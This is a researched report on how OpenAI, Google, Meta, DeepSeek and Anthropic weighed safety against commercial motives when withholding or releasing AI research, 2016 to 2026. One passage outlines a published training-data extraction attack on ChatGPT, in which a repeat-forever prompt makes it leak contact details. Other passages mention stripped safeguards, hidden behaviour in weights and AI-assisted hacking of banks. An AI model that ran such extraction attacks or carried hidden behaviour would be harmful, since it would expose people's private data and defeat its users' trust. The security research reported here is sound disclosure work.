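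On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to PBS. Musk said he would appeal. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission (Bloomberg Law, *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI had promised to share its research or whether its reasons for stopping were sincere.

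### The six questions

OpenAI withheld the working GPT-2 model, which a spammer could use, but published the method, which a competitor could use. With GPT-4, it let the public use the model but withheld the method. Details such as the number of parameters are useful to a competitor but not to a spammer. Withholding them could still matter for safety if they would help someone unscrupulous build a more powerful and unsafe AI, the danger Sutskever described in 2016.

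OpenAI lost goodwill among researchers, but no sales, through its secrecy about GPT-2. Withholding the weights of GPT-3 and GPT-4 brought in money, because customers had to pay for access. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 for months at its own expense, which is better evidence of concern about safety than its secrecy.

OpenAI first gave safety as a reason for withholding research before it had anything to sell, which is some evidence that the concern was sincere. Its commercial reasons for and against openness changed more. Openness helped OpenAI hire in 2016, seemed likely to help Google in 2018, seemed useful for competing with Stability in 2022, and became attractive again after DeepSeek's success in 2025. From 2023 OpenAI publicly admitted to competitive motives, so safety no longer served to hide them, though it remained the more respectable reason.

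Specialists without a stake in OpenAI disagreed about the danger. Alexander had argued for secrecy about powerful AI before OpenAI withheld anything. Leahy withheld his own copy of GPT-2, but many academics thought that model was harmless. Hassabis agreed that full openness was dangerous, though Google would also have suffered if a rival gave away equally good technology. Outsiders could not judge the case for secrecy about GPT-4 in any detail, because OpenAI did not explain which of the withheld facts were dangerous.

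The staged release was a narrow measure with an end date, much like coordinated disclosure. OpenAI set no end date for the secrecy about GPT-4's size and methods. It could have published the details of older models once competitors had overtaken them, since competition and safety would then be weak reasons for secrecy.

Gokaslan and Cohen's release is the closest thing to a test of what would have happened without OpenAI's precautions. Their full-sized model was public for more than ten weeks before OpenAI's, and nobody reported the wave of fake news that some headlines had predicted. The harm OpenAI had described appeared later, with better models. In May 2024 the company reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns, linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models to write posts and comments. None had gained a much larger audience as a result. OpenAI could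 close the campaigns' accounts because they were using its service, which supports its argument for selling access instead of releasing weights.

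## Google's published and withheld research, 2017 to 2026

OpenAI built GPT-2 and its later models on a design that Google had published. Google later held back its own chatbot, and it published less research after ChatGPT overtook that chatbot. Google's executives gave safety reasons for some of these decisions and openly commercial reasons for others.

### The transformer paper

In June 2017 Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer and six colleagues published *Attention Is All You Need*, which described the transformer, a neural network they had designed at Google for translation. Earlier systems mostly read a sentence one word at a time, so a computer had to finish each step before starting the next. A transformer takes in all the words at once. For each word, it calculates how relevant every other word is and draws most heavily on the relevant ones. Chips can do these calculations at the same time,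 which made it practical to train much larger networks. The largest model in the paper beat earlier systems at translating English into German after three and a half days of training on eight chips.

Google released code as well as the paper. It had also applied for a patent, granted in 2019, but is not known to have used it against a rival. OpenAI adopted the design within a year, and the T in GPT stands for "transformer". Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, says the paper's wide circulation sped up the development of large language models, including OpenAI's.

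Google benefited too, and by the end of 2019 it was using a transformer called BERT to interpret search queries. Albergotti notes that promising academics they could keep publishing had also helped technology companies hire them. But Google lost the chance to be the only company with the design, and all eight authors eventually left, several to start AI companies.

Secrecy might not have protected Google for long. The transformer built on a method called attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had published in 2014, so another laboratory could have developed it too. Google's researchers could also have taken the idea to new employers. The 2017 paper was about translation, so Google's managers had little reason to see it as the basis of a future competitor's main product.

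### The chatbot Google held back

In January 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Human judges rated 79 percent of its replies as sensible and specific, compared with 86 percent of people's replies. Google published the method but did not let outsiders try the chatbot, citing the difficulty of dealing with safety and bias.

Two of the chatbot's developers, Daniel De Freitas and Shazeer, wanted to release it. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening* (2023), executives refused because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which offered chatbots to the public. Google went on to develop a larger chatbot, LaMDA, and in August 2022 began letting small groups try it on a few narrow tasks.

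OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. At a staff meeting in December, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, answered that such models could make things up and that Google had more "reputational risk" than a start-up. People rely on Google for correct answers, so a chatbot that invented facts could damage Google's main product.

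Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Advertising brought in nearly four fifths of its parent company's revenue in 2022, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on ads. That threat helps explain why Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT came out, an episode that Nolan (2026) recalls in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

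Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that the head of AI governance had overruled a risk assessment by members of her team who thought Bard was not ready. Google said responsible AI remained a priority.

The quick launch makes it hard to believe that harm to users was the decisive reason Google had waited, since ChatGPT's success did not make Google's chatbot any more truthful. It did reduce the risk to Google's reputation, because the public had already seen another company's chatbot make mistakes. A cautious company might also reason that a second chatbot adds less harm than the first, but Google stayed cautious only until waiting put it at a commercial disadvantage.

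Some of the concern was justified. Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in its first advertisement, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In a more serious case, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI and Google in 2024, alleging that Character.AI's chatbots had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on her claim.

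### Publishing less after ChatGPT

Dean had long encouraged Google's researchers to publish as academics do. In February 2023, according to the *Washington Post*'s *Google shared AI knowledge with the world — until ChatGPT caught up* (2023), he told them that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, and that Google would now share its discoveries only after turning them into products.

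The effect soon showed in Google's reports on its models. In April 2022 Google had disclosed that its language model PaLM had 540 billion parameters and had been trained on 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In its May 2023 report on PaLM 2, it withheld the model's size and design details. It also disclosed little about how the best models in its next family, Gemini, worked.

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and the London-based DeepMind, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Two years later the *Financial Times* reported on the combined laboratory's publishing rules, drawing on seven current and former researchers. Papers on generative AI that managers considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and authors had to persuade more people before publishing anything. The laboratory completely blocked some papers with sensitive information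 about Gemini, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper under the new rules.

This kind of embargo resembles the delay that lets a company file a patent before its scientists publish. Six months is a long time in AI, so rivals who read the paper may learn what Google knew two models earlier. The researchers can still claim the work, but someone else may publish it first during the delay.

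The *Financial Times* also reported researchers' claims that the company had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, as Sherwood News recounts in *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Such results might be useful to customers, but a competitor can't build much from learning that Gemini did badly on a test, so an embargo doesn't explain why they would be withheld.

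Similar complaints had arisen before ChatGPT. In 2020 Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), warned of energy use, biased training data, and fluent text that readers mistake for understanding. Dean said the authors had ignored relevant research and not allowed enough time for review. Gebru said Google fired her in the dispute, while Google said she had resigned.

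In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) writes that DeepMind responded to the 2025 report by saying it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research. In January 2026, Hassabis told Albergotti that there was "so much commercial pressure" that companies could not share some work as openly, which he called a shame but understandable (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, 2026). He also said that slower progress might be good because there was so much left to think through, but he did not give this as Google's motive for secrecy.

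### The paper on a flaw in ChatGPT

One of the *Financial Times*' sources said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like a hostile move in a quarrel with OpenAI. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws and said it routinely published such papers under a responsible disclosure policy.

Google's researchers have publicly disclosed at least one serious flaw in ChatGPT. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described it in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it sometimes stopped and produced passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 such passages. They told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August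 2023 and published 90 days later.

The paper shows that DeepMind did not block all such work, but not how hard it was to get approval. Carlini left for Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that getting approval had become considerably harder over the years, and that he could write his papers only because he was willing to "just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He argued that research on security flaws should be open by default and that a scientific paper should not need "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He did not describe particular disputes, and he praised his colleagues and immediate managers, so he had no obvious wish to embarrass them.

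Both accounts of the blocked paper could be true. A company can have a sound disclosure policy and still stop one paper for diplomatic reasons. If the policy were the only obstacle, the paper should have come out after OpenAI had time to fix the flaw. Outsiders cannot check whether the paper was published, because the source did not identify it.

DeepMind may have lost staff because of the stricter rules. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks where technical workers go. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind accounted for 49 percent of hires into research and advanced engineering jobs in 2022–23, but 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and its researchers suggest that the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. That would fit Scott Stern's finding that scientists value the right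 to publish. But DeepMind was also falling behind its rivals, which were offering recruits large sums. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the past year, 25 percent went to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI. Both companies also keep their most valuable methods secret, so a general dislike of secrecy can't explain most of those moves.

### AlphaFold 3

DeepMind's most admired contribution to science was AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. The company published the code in 2021, and biologists used it widely. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules. Most drugs are small molecules, so the new version was much more valuable to drug companies.

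*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024. The paper described the program's steps but did not include the code or the weights. Scientists could use a free website for non-commercial work, at first for ten predictions a day and only with a short list of small molecules, so they could not, for example, test how a protein would bind a new drug candidate.

More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter to *Nature*. They argued that others could not check or build on the claims without the code, and that the journal had broken its own policy, which normally requires authors to make code available. One of the signers, Roland Dunbrack, had asked for the code while reviewing the paper for *Nature* but had not received it.

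DeepMind gave a commercial reason. Pushmeet Kohli, who led its scientific research, told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Four months earlier, Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs with AlphaFold, had signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth up to almost $3 billion.

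The journal's editor, Magdalena Skipper, also said that editors consider biosecurity when they decide whether to insist on code. Such a program could conceivably help someone design a toxin. DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts about the model's risks and benefits. *Nature* also argued in an editorial that companies do much of the world's research, and that journals should find ways to publish it.

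The restrictions fit the commercial reason better than the biosecurity one. The limit on small molecules withheld what a competing drug designer would want most. Biosecurity could justify checking who used the program, but it would not explain giving a respectable drug company less access than a university.

Within days of the protest, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. On 11 November 2024 it published the code and gave the weights to academics who applied for them, but prohibited commercial use. By then other groups were building their own versions from the published description. Researchers at MIT released one, Boltz-1, less than a week later and allowed commercial use. No attack using such a program has become public, though two years is a short time to judge such a danger.

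### Silence about extinction

In September 2026 a former DeepMind spokesperson said that Google had enforced silence among its staff about the risk of human extinction. This account is evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe is always good for business.

A dispute from 2022 fits that account. Marcus Hutter, a senior DeepMind researcher who also held a university post, had co-written a paper arguing that a sufficiently advanced AI might compete with people for resources, with fatal results if people lost. When Vice named DeepMind in a headline about the paper, the company asked to have its name removed. It said Hutter had worked on the paper only in his university role and the paper listed his DeepMind affiliation by mistake. A spokesperson added that DeepMind's staff held a wide range of views. The request may have been an ordinary correction, but a company that saw the warning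 as free advertising would have had little reason to make it.

Whatever limits DeepMind placed on discussing extinction risk, the company and its executives sometimes raised it publicly. In May 2023 Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and so did Lila Ibrahim, another DeepMind executive (Fortune, 2026). In April 2025 DeepMind published a long paper on the safety of human-level AI, which listed outcomes that "permanently destroy humanity" among the possible severe harms (Fortune, 2025). The company may have let senior people raise the subject in approved words while discouraging everyone else. A spokesperson would know what the press office allowed, but perhaps less about what researchers could say among themselves or at conferences.

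Google's contracts may also have discouraged people from speaking. Many British employees had signed a promise never to criticise the company, even after leaving. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October 2026 over Google's military and Israeli contracts, publicly broke that promise. Dozens of her former colleagues then discussed the clause, and one told the *Washington Post* that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people", according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026).

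Google partly conceded to that complaint. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that an executive told British staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google had also dropped the lifetime ban from new contracts and said employees could raise safety concerns internally. Staff wanted the ban removed from existing contracts too. The clause covered criticism of any kind, so it is not evidence of a policy about extinction. But because of the clause, a small number of public complaints from former employees would be poor evidence that all was well.

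The spokesperson's account is evidence against the theory that warnings of extinction are advertising, because a company does not normally suppress its own advertisements. Google presumably expected such warnings to frighten customers or attract regulators. It already sells trusted products to billions of people, so it has more to lose from that than a young company does, and it does not need a dramatic story to raise money.

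For the same reason, the account reveals little about other companies. A warning that would hurt Google might help a start-up looking for investors. When an Anthropic researcher warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, some observers called it a public-relations blunder and others called it marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Google's silence also does not show that its executives privately believed in the danger, since they may have thought the warnings wrong or worried that journalists would exaggerate them.

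### What Google still publishes

Google still releases a good deal of research. In September 2026, DeepMind published predictions of the effects of every possible single-letter change in the human genome, Fortune reported. There are about nine billion predictions, because each of the genome's roughly three billion letters can change to any of three others. In November 2026, DeepMind's website also offered Gemma, a family of open-weight models separate from Gemini.

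When the 2025 rules became known, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, CEO of the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold as readily again (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The genome predictions suggest she was too pessimistic about biology. But Google has become much more secretive about how it builds its best language models, and Stanford HAI lists it among the companies that no longer disclose basic facts about several of their largest systems.

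The researchers' projects have also changed, which counting papers would not capture. Nolan, citing the *Financial Times*, notes that by July 2026 DeepMind had moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other projects within a year. Some went to genomics or nuclear fusion, but others went to Gemini, where they are less likely to produce papers that Google will let them publish.

### How Google's reasons hold up

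The six questions give different answers for different decisions. They are least useful for the 2023 change and the embargo, because Google did not claim that either protected the public. Dean mentioned OpenAI reading Google's papers, and Hassabis mentioned commercial pressure. Critics can object to this secrecy, but they can't accuse Google of justifying it with a false safety claim. Google's example also shows that a leading AI company can admit to protecting its lead without much damage, so others have less need to invent safety reasons than critics suppose.

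Google gave safety reasons for holding back Meena. It withheld the chatbot, which could mislead or offend people, but published the method, which was more useful to rivals. By waiting, Google lost two valuable employees and its chance to be first, though it may not have expected to lose so much. Waiting also protected its search advertising from disruption by a chatbot in the meantime. Outside researchers, including Gebru's co-authors, agreed that fluent but unreliable text was a real problem. Google also ran limited trials of LaMDA, a narrower measure than withholding it entirely. This evidence suggests real concern, but the launch of Bard suggests that the concern was weaker than the fear of losing to OpenAI.

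DeepMind openly withheld parts of AlphaFold 3 that competitors of its sister company, Isomorphic, wanted. It accepted a narrower restriction only after the protest, and that restriction still protected Isomorphic. DeepMind's motives for suppressing unflattering results are harder to defend, because Google's lead did not depend on those papers and withholding them protected only Google.

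## Meta and DeepSeek release their models, 2023 to 2026

Companies may cite safety to hide a commercial motive for keeping research secret, and they can also present a business decision to give models away as a public service. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek both had something to gain from letting anyone download models that cost millions of dollars to train.

### What Meta gave away

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on a public message board, and Meta could not take them back. That July Meta released Llama 2, which almost anyone could download, change and build into a product for free.

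The main exception was that a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed Meta's permission to use it. The licence also forbade using Llama's output to improve other language models, a ban Meta relaxed in 2024. These terms restricted large competitors such as Google and Apple but did not stop spammers. Meta prohibited dangerous uses in a separate policy, but had no way to enforce it on other people's computers.

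Meta also became more secretive about its training data. Its paper on the first LLaMA listed the sources, which included a collection of pirated books. Authors sued in early July 2023, and later that month Meta described Llama 2's data only as publicly available online material. Zuckerberg calls the Llama models open source. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that many people reserve that term for models whose developers also share the training data and code, which few developers do.

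### Zuckerberg's case for open models

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, published an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, giving his reasons for making Meta's models public. Meta released Llama 3.1 the same day. Its largest version had 405 billion parameters and came close to the best closed models on many tests.

In the letter, Zuckerberg argued that open models were safer. A model might do harm by accident, for example by giving bad health advice, but more people could examine an open model and find such faults. Criminals might misuse an open model, but governments and large companies could stop them by running the same models on far more computers. Hostile states would probably steal closed models anyway, he wrote, so secrecy would mostly hurt small companies and universities. Shevlane and Dafoe's caution about publishing applies to the argument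 about criminals, because extra computers help a company filter spam but don't let a hospital cure a new disease in the week it appears.

Zuckerberg also explained how openness helped Meta. Apple's fees and rules had kept Meta from building some products for the iPhone, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor for AI as well. If Llama became a standard, outside developers would improve the software and chips that Meta used to run it. Publishing its server designs had already saved Meta billions of dollars in a similar way. He added that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so giving Llama away did not cost Meta revenue as it would have cost OpenAI. That February, he had told investors that openness also helped with recruiting.

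Programmers use the term "commoditising the complement" for a strategy in which a company makes money from one product and benefits when the products people use with it become cheap. The blog post *If Research Is Truly Useful, Why Not Keep It Secret?* (2026) applies the idea to Meta, which earns its money from advertising. Free models can improve Meta's apps and reduce what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for their own models. TIME reported in 2024 that the strategy had put Meta's competitors under financial pressure. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) mentions doubters who thought Meta had embraced openness because it came late to AI.

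### Caution in 2025 and new releases in 2026

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that AI far beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025) notes in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* that Zuckerberg had already said in 2024 that more capable models might not be safe to release.

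On a call with investors the same day, Zuckerberg denied that his thinking had changed much. He also gave a commercial reason for holding models back. Some had become too large for most people to run, he said, so releasing them might mainly help competitors.

Meta then developed models it could keep to itself and charge for, according to a news story in Jewish World Review. By July 2026, customers were paying to use its closed model Muse Spark. Yann LeCun had left Meta in late 2025, partly because he thought its research lab was restricting publication, according to *If Research Is Truly Useful*.

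Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. The model has 30 billion parameters, small enough for a home computer, and its licence allows commercial use (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Meta also promised to release a version of its stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2.

Zuckerberg defended the decision in Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that the greatest danger was a few companies or governments controlling the most powerful AI. If only one person had an AI that was superb at hacking, he reasoned, nobody else would be safe, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their own systems. He was less sure about biological weapons and proposed changing the strategy if harmful examples emerged, though by then it would be too late to recall the weights.

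Two passages in the essay fit Meta's interests closely. Zuckerberg had written in 2024 that releasing a model gave away no massive advantage, because competitors advanced so quickly, but in the essay he wrote that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He also defended distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) as learning from "anything you can observe", though Meta's licence had once forbidden people to distil Llama. By 2026 Meta was trying to catch up, and Bloomberg had reported the previous December that Meta was using other companies' open models to train a new one. PPC Land pointed out that the essay does not mention advertising.

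Meta released the stronger model on 15 October, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, and its licence limits commercial use. Meta gave it extra safety training and said it had met the company's thresholds for release, but had not yet published the full evaluation report. The roughly two months between the August promise and the release of the weights gave Meta time for testing, but Meta also kept the model to itself for about as long as the lead Zuckerberg had called valuable.

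| Date | Zuckerberg's position | Meta's place in the market | Evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Open models are safer | Close behind the leaders | Deepfakes and spam, but little sign that models helped people make weapons |
| July 2025 | Meta must be careful about what it releases | Llama 4 had disappointed developers, and Meta was spending billions on a new laboratory | OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer rule out that their newest models would help people make biological weapons |
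| August 2026 | Concentrated control is the greater danger | Behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with strong open models coming from China | AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies |

Both the market and the evidence had changed by July 2025, so the timing of Zuckerberg's warning reveals little about his motive. Meta's return to openness is a better guide to it, because the company released more even though the evidence of danger had grown by August 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. He pointed to the hacking incidents and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something much more capable.

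Zuckerberg could defend the releases on the grounds that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was already free to download, so another open model added less danger than it would have a year earlier. But that doesn't explain why Meta had kept Muse Spark closed only weeks before. Meta's commercial position explains both choices better. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described the releases as a new start for a struggling strategy.

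### DeepSeek's detailed papers

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, discloses more about its methods than Meta does about its newest models. It published the weights, size (671 billion parameters), design, and training computing time of its V3 model, released in December 2024. It estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments.

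DeepSeek's papers contain ideas that competitors can use. A transformer normally stores information about every earlier token while generating text, and with long texts this fills the chip's memory. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores a compressed version instead. The company reported in 2024 that this had cut the stored information by 93 percent compared with its previous large model.

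In January 2025 DeepSeek also explained how it had taught its R1 model to reason. The model attempted each mathematics or programming problem several times, and software checked the answers. Training then made the model more likely to repeat what it had done in attempts that scored above average for that problem. OpenAI had withheld most information of this kind when it released o1 four months earlier.

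DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained the policy to the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in July 2024. He thought a lead protected by secrecy would not last, since others had been catching up with OpenAI even though it was closed. In his view, the company's lasting advantage was its staff and what they learned together. He said that DeepSeek lost little by publishing, that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that publishing earned the company respect and helped it attract talented people. Liang considered a strong community of developers more important than closing the models to make money, and he said DeepSeek would stay open. University scientists publish for much the same rewards, apart from the community of developers.

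DeepSeek gave up more than Meta did by releasing its models, because it sells access to them and other companies can host the same weights and undercut it. Meta sold no access to Llama when it first gave the models away. DeepSeek's choice supports Liang's claim that he was not mainly trying to maximise revenue. But he gave the interview when few people outside China had heard of his company, and new companies gain the most from the attention that a release brings.

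DeepSeek has not released its training data, which makes it harder for outsiders to test the most serious accusation against it. OpenAI and Anthropic say that it trained its models on the output of theirs without permission. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train the underlying model might contain text written by other AI systems.

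### The House chairs' warning

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026), Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The report compares the trend with the spread of cheap telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

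The committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer.

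The chairs worry that Chinese models might behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests don't detect, and that the models are hard to trace once people adapt and rename them. They also worry that criminals can remove a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Finally, they worry that companies that build on cheap models may find later versions expensive or unavailable, since some new licences already require large users to negotiate terms.

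The evidence is strongest for the danger of hacking. The National Institute of Standards and Technology found that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model. In late September and early October, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the chairs, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But any open-weight model with the same abilities, including an American one, would pose this danger.

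The comparison with Huawei is weaker. A telephone network depends on its supplier for repairs and updates, while Airbnb can keep running a downloaded model on American computers without contacting Alibaba. The weights could still contain hidden behaviour, so testing the models makes sense.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations. The chairs want the government to support American open models, test Chinese ones systematically, and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Supporting American models is industrial policy, and the chairs say openly that they want American companies to compete. The proposed bar on Chinese models is much narrower than a general ban, which would have done more to protect American companies from competition.

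Opponents had been calling such warnings protectionist for months. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily made the charge in the title of *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026). American companies objected too. The Little Tech Association, a group of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, asked the government not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, according to *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026) in Science and Technology Daily, another Chinese state newspaper. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others warned in their July letter that "premature restrictions" could stifle competition (Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*).

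American AI companies have money at stake. The Edge Singapore notes that nearly free Chinese models cut into the revenue these companies need to recover their spending on data centres. The companies' opponents have interests too. Small companies want cheap models, Nvidia sells chips to people who run models of any origin, and Chinese state newspapers favour Chinese exports. Zuckerberg also opposes restrictions on Chinese models, although they compete with Meta's. Restrictions would deprive Meta of useful training material, and a rule against foreign open models might later cover American ones.

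### Who gains from openness

While the leading company gains from secrecy, a company behind it can gain from openness, because a free model that is almost as good limits what the leader can charge. In early 2026, according to *If Research Is Truly Useful*, a million input tokens cost about $0.60 with Kimi K2.5, a recent Chinese open model, and $5 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company behind may lose little by giving its model away, because few customers would have paid much for a second-best model.

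Several cases do not fit the pattern of companies publishing when they are behind and keeping their work secret when they are ahead. Google published the transformer when it was ahead. OpenAI's leaders discussed an open model in 2022 as a way to weaken Stability AI, a smaller rival, and in 2025 OpenAI released open-weight models while still among the leaders. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips but gives away models and software, because people who use them need chips. Meta was behind when it kept Muse Spark closed because it wanted to sell it.

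What a company sells therefore predicts its openness better than its rank does. Nvidia and Meta gave away things that helped their main businesses, and Meta stopped when it began to charge for models. DeepSeek's openness is harder to explain this way because it gives away the same models it sells access to. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, goes further by publishing the training data and code for its OLMo models as well as the weights. It has no product to protect, though openness probably helps its reputation and chances of getting grants.

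DeepSeek's openness may also depend on the Chinese government. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called for open-source AI in a July 2026 speech but also asked for security and control. The House chairs mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If a Chinese company took the lead and still published its best weights, that would be much stronger evidence of its commitment to openness than anything it did while catching up.

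## Anthropic restricts its models and calls for slower development, 2022 to 2026

Unlike DeepSeek, which publishes methods that its competitors can use, Anthropic withholds its methods and says it does so for safety. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought AI could be enormously useful or catastrophic. It has since held back models several times, sometimes to its own disadvantage, but it has also weakened some of its promises. Some critics accuse it of exaggerating the danger of AI to hurt competitors, while others think it takes the danger too lightly.

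### What Anthropic publishes

According to *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic publishes research on making models honest and harmless, and on checking whether they are. It generally does not publish research that makes models more capable or more efficient, because it does "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

OpenAI said it withheld GPT-2 because spammers might misuse the model. Anthropic gives a different reason for withholding its methods, which is that if AI improves too quickly, nobody will have time to make it safe. On that view, any method that helps a competitor build a better model is dangerous, so the policy protects Anthropic's lead whether or not the company is sincere. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than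 anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. The methods Anthropic withholds are therefore probably both what its competitors want most and what would speed up the field most.

Some of what Anthropic publishes is also commercially useful. In 2022 it described how it trained an assistant using people's ratings of its answers, and released many of the ratings. Later that year it described a way to train a model to criticise its own answers against a list of principles. Anthropic counts both as safety research but accepts that such techniques are often "economically valuable". Other companies could use them to make chatbots that customers liked better.

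### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and it quickly gained millions of users. Anthropic began offering Claude more widely in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic's paper of April 2022 confirms that it had a working assistant well before ChatGPT came out. By waiting, the company may have lost the chance to release the first widely popular chatbot. But nobody knew in 2022 how popular chatbots would be, and Anthropic was a small company that might have struggled to serve so many users. Google, which had far more computers, also held its chatbot back.

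Anthropic's stated reason in 2023 implied that it would avoid releasing models far ahead of everyone else's. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than GPT-4 on most common tests. Some early supporters had understood that the company would not advance the state of the art.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends leading the field as part of a "Race to the Top". He argues that if a careful company succeeds, its competitors copy its precautions to attract the same employees and customers. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counters in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's precautions are still badly inadequate, so getting others to copy them does not make up for encouraging them to race.

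### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos wrote a working attack 181 times. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

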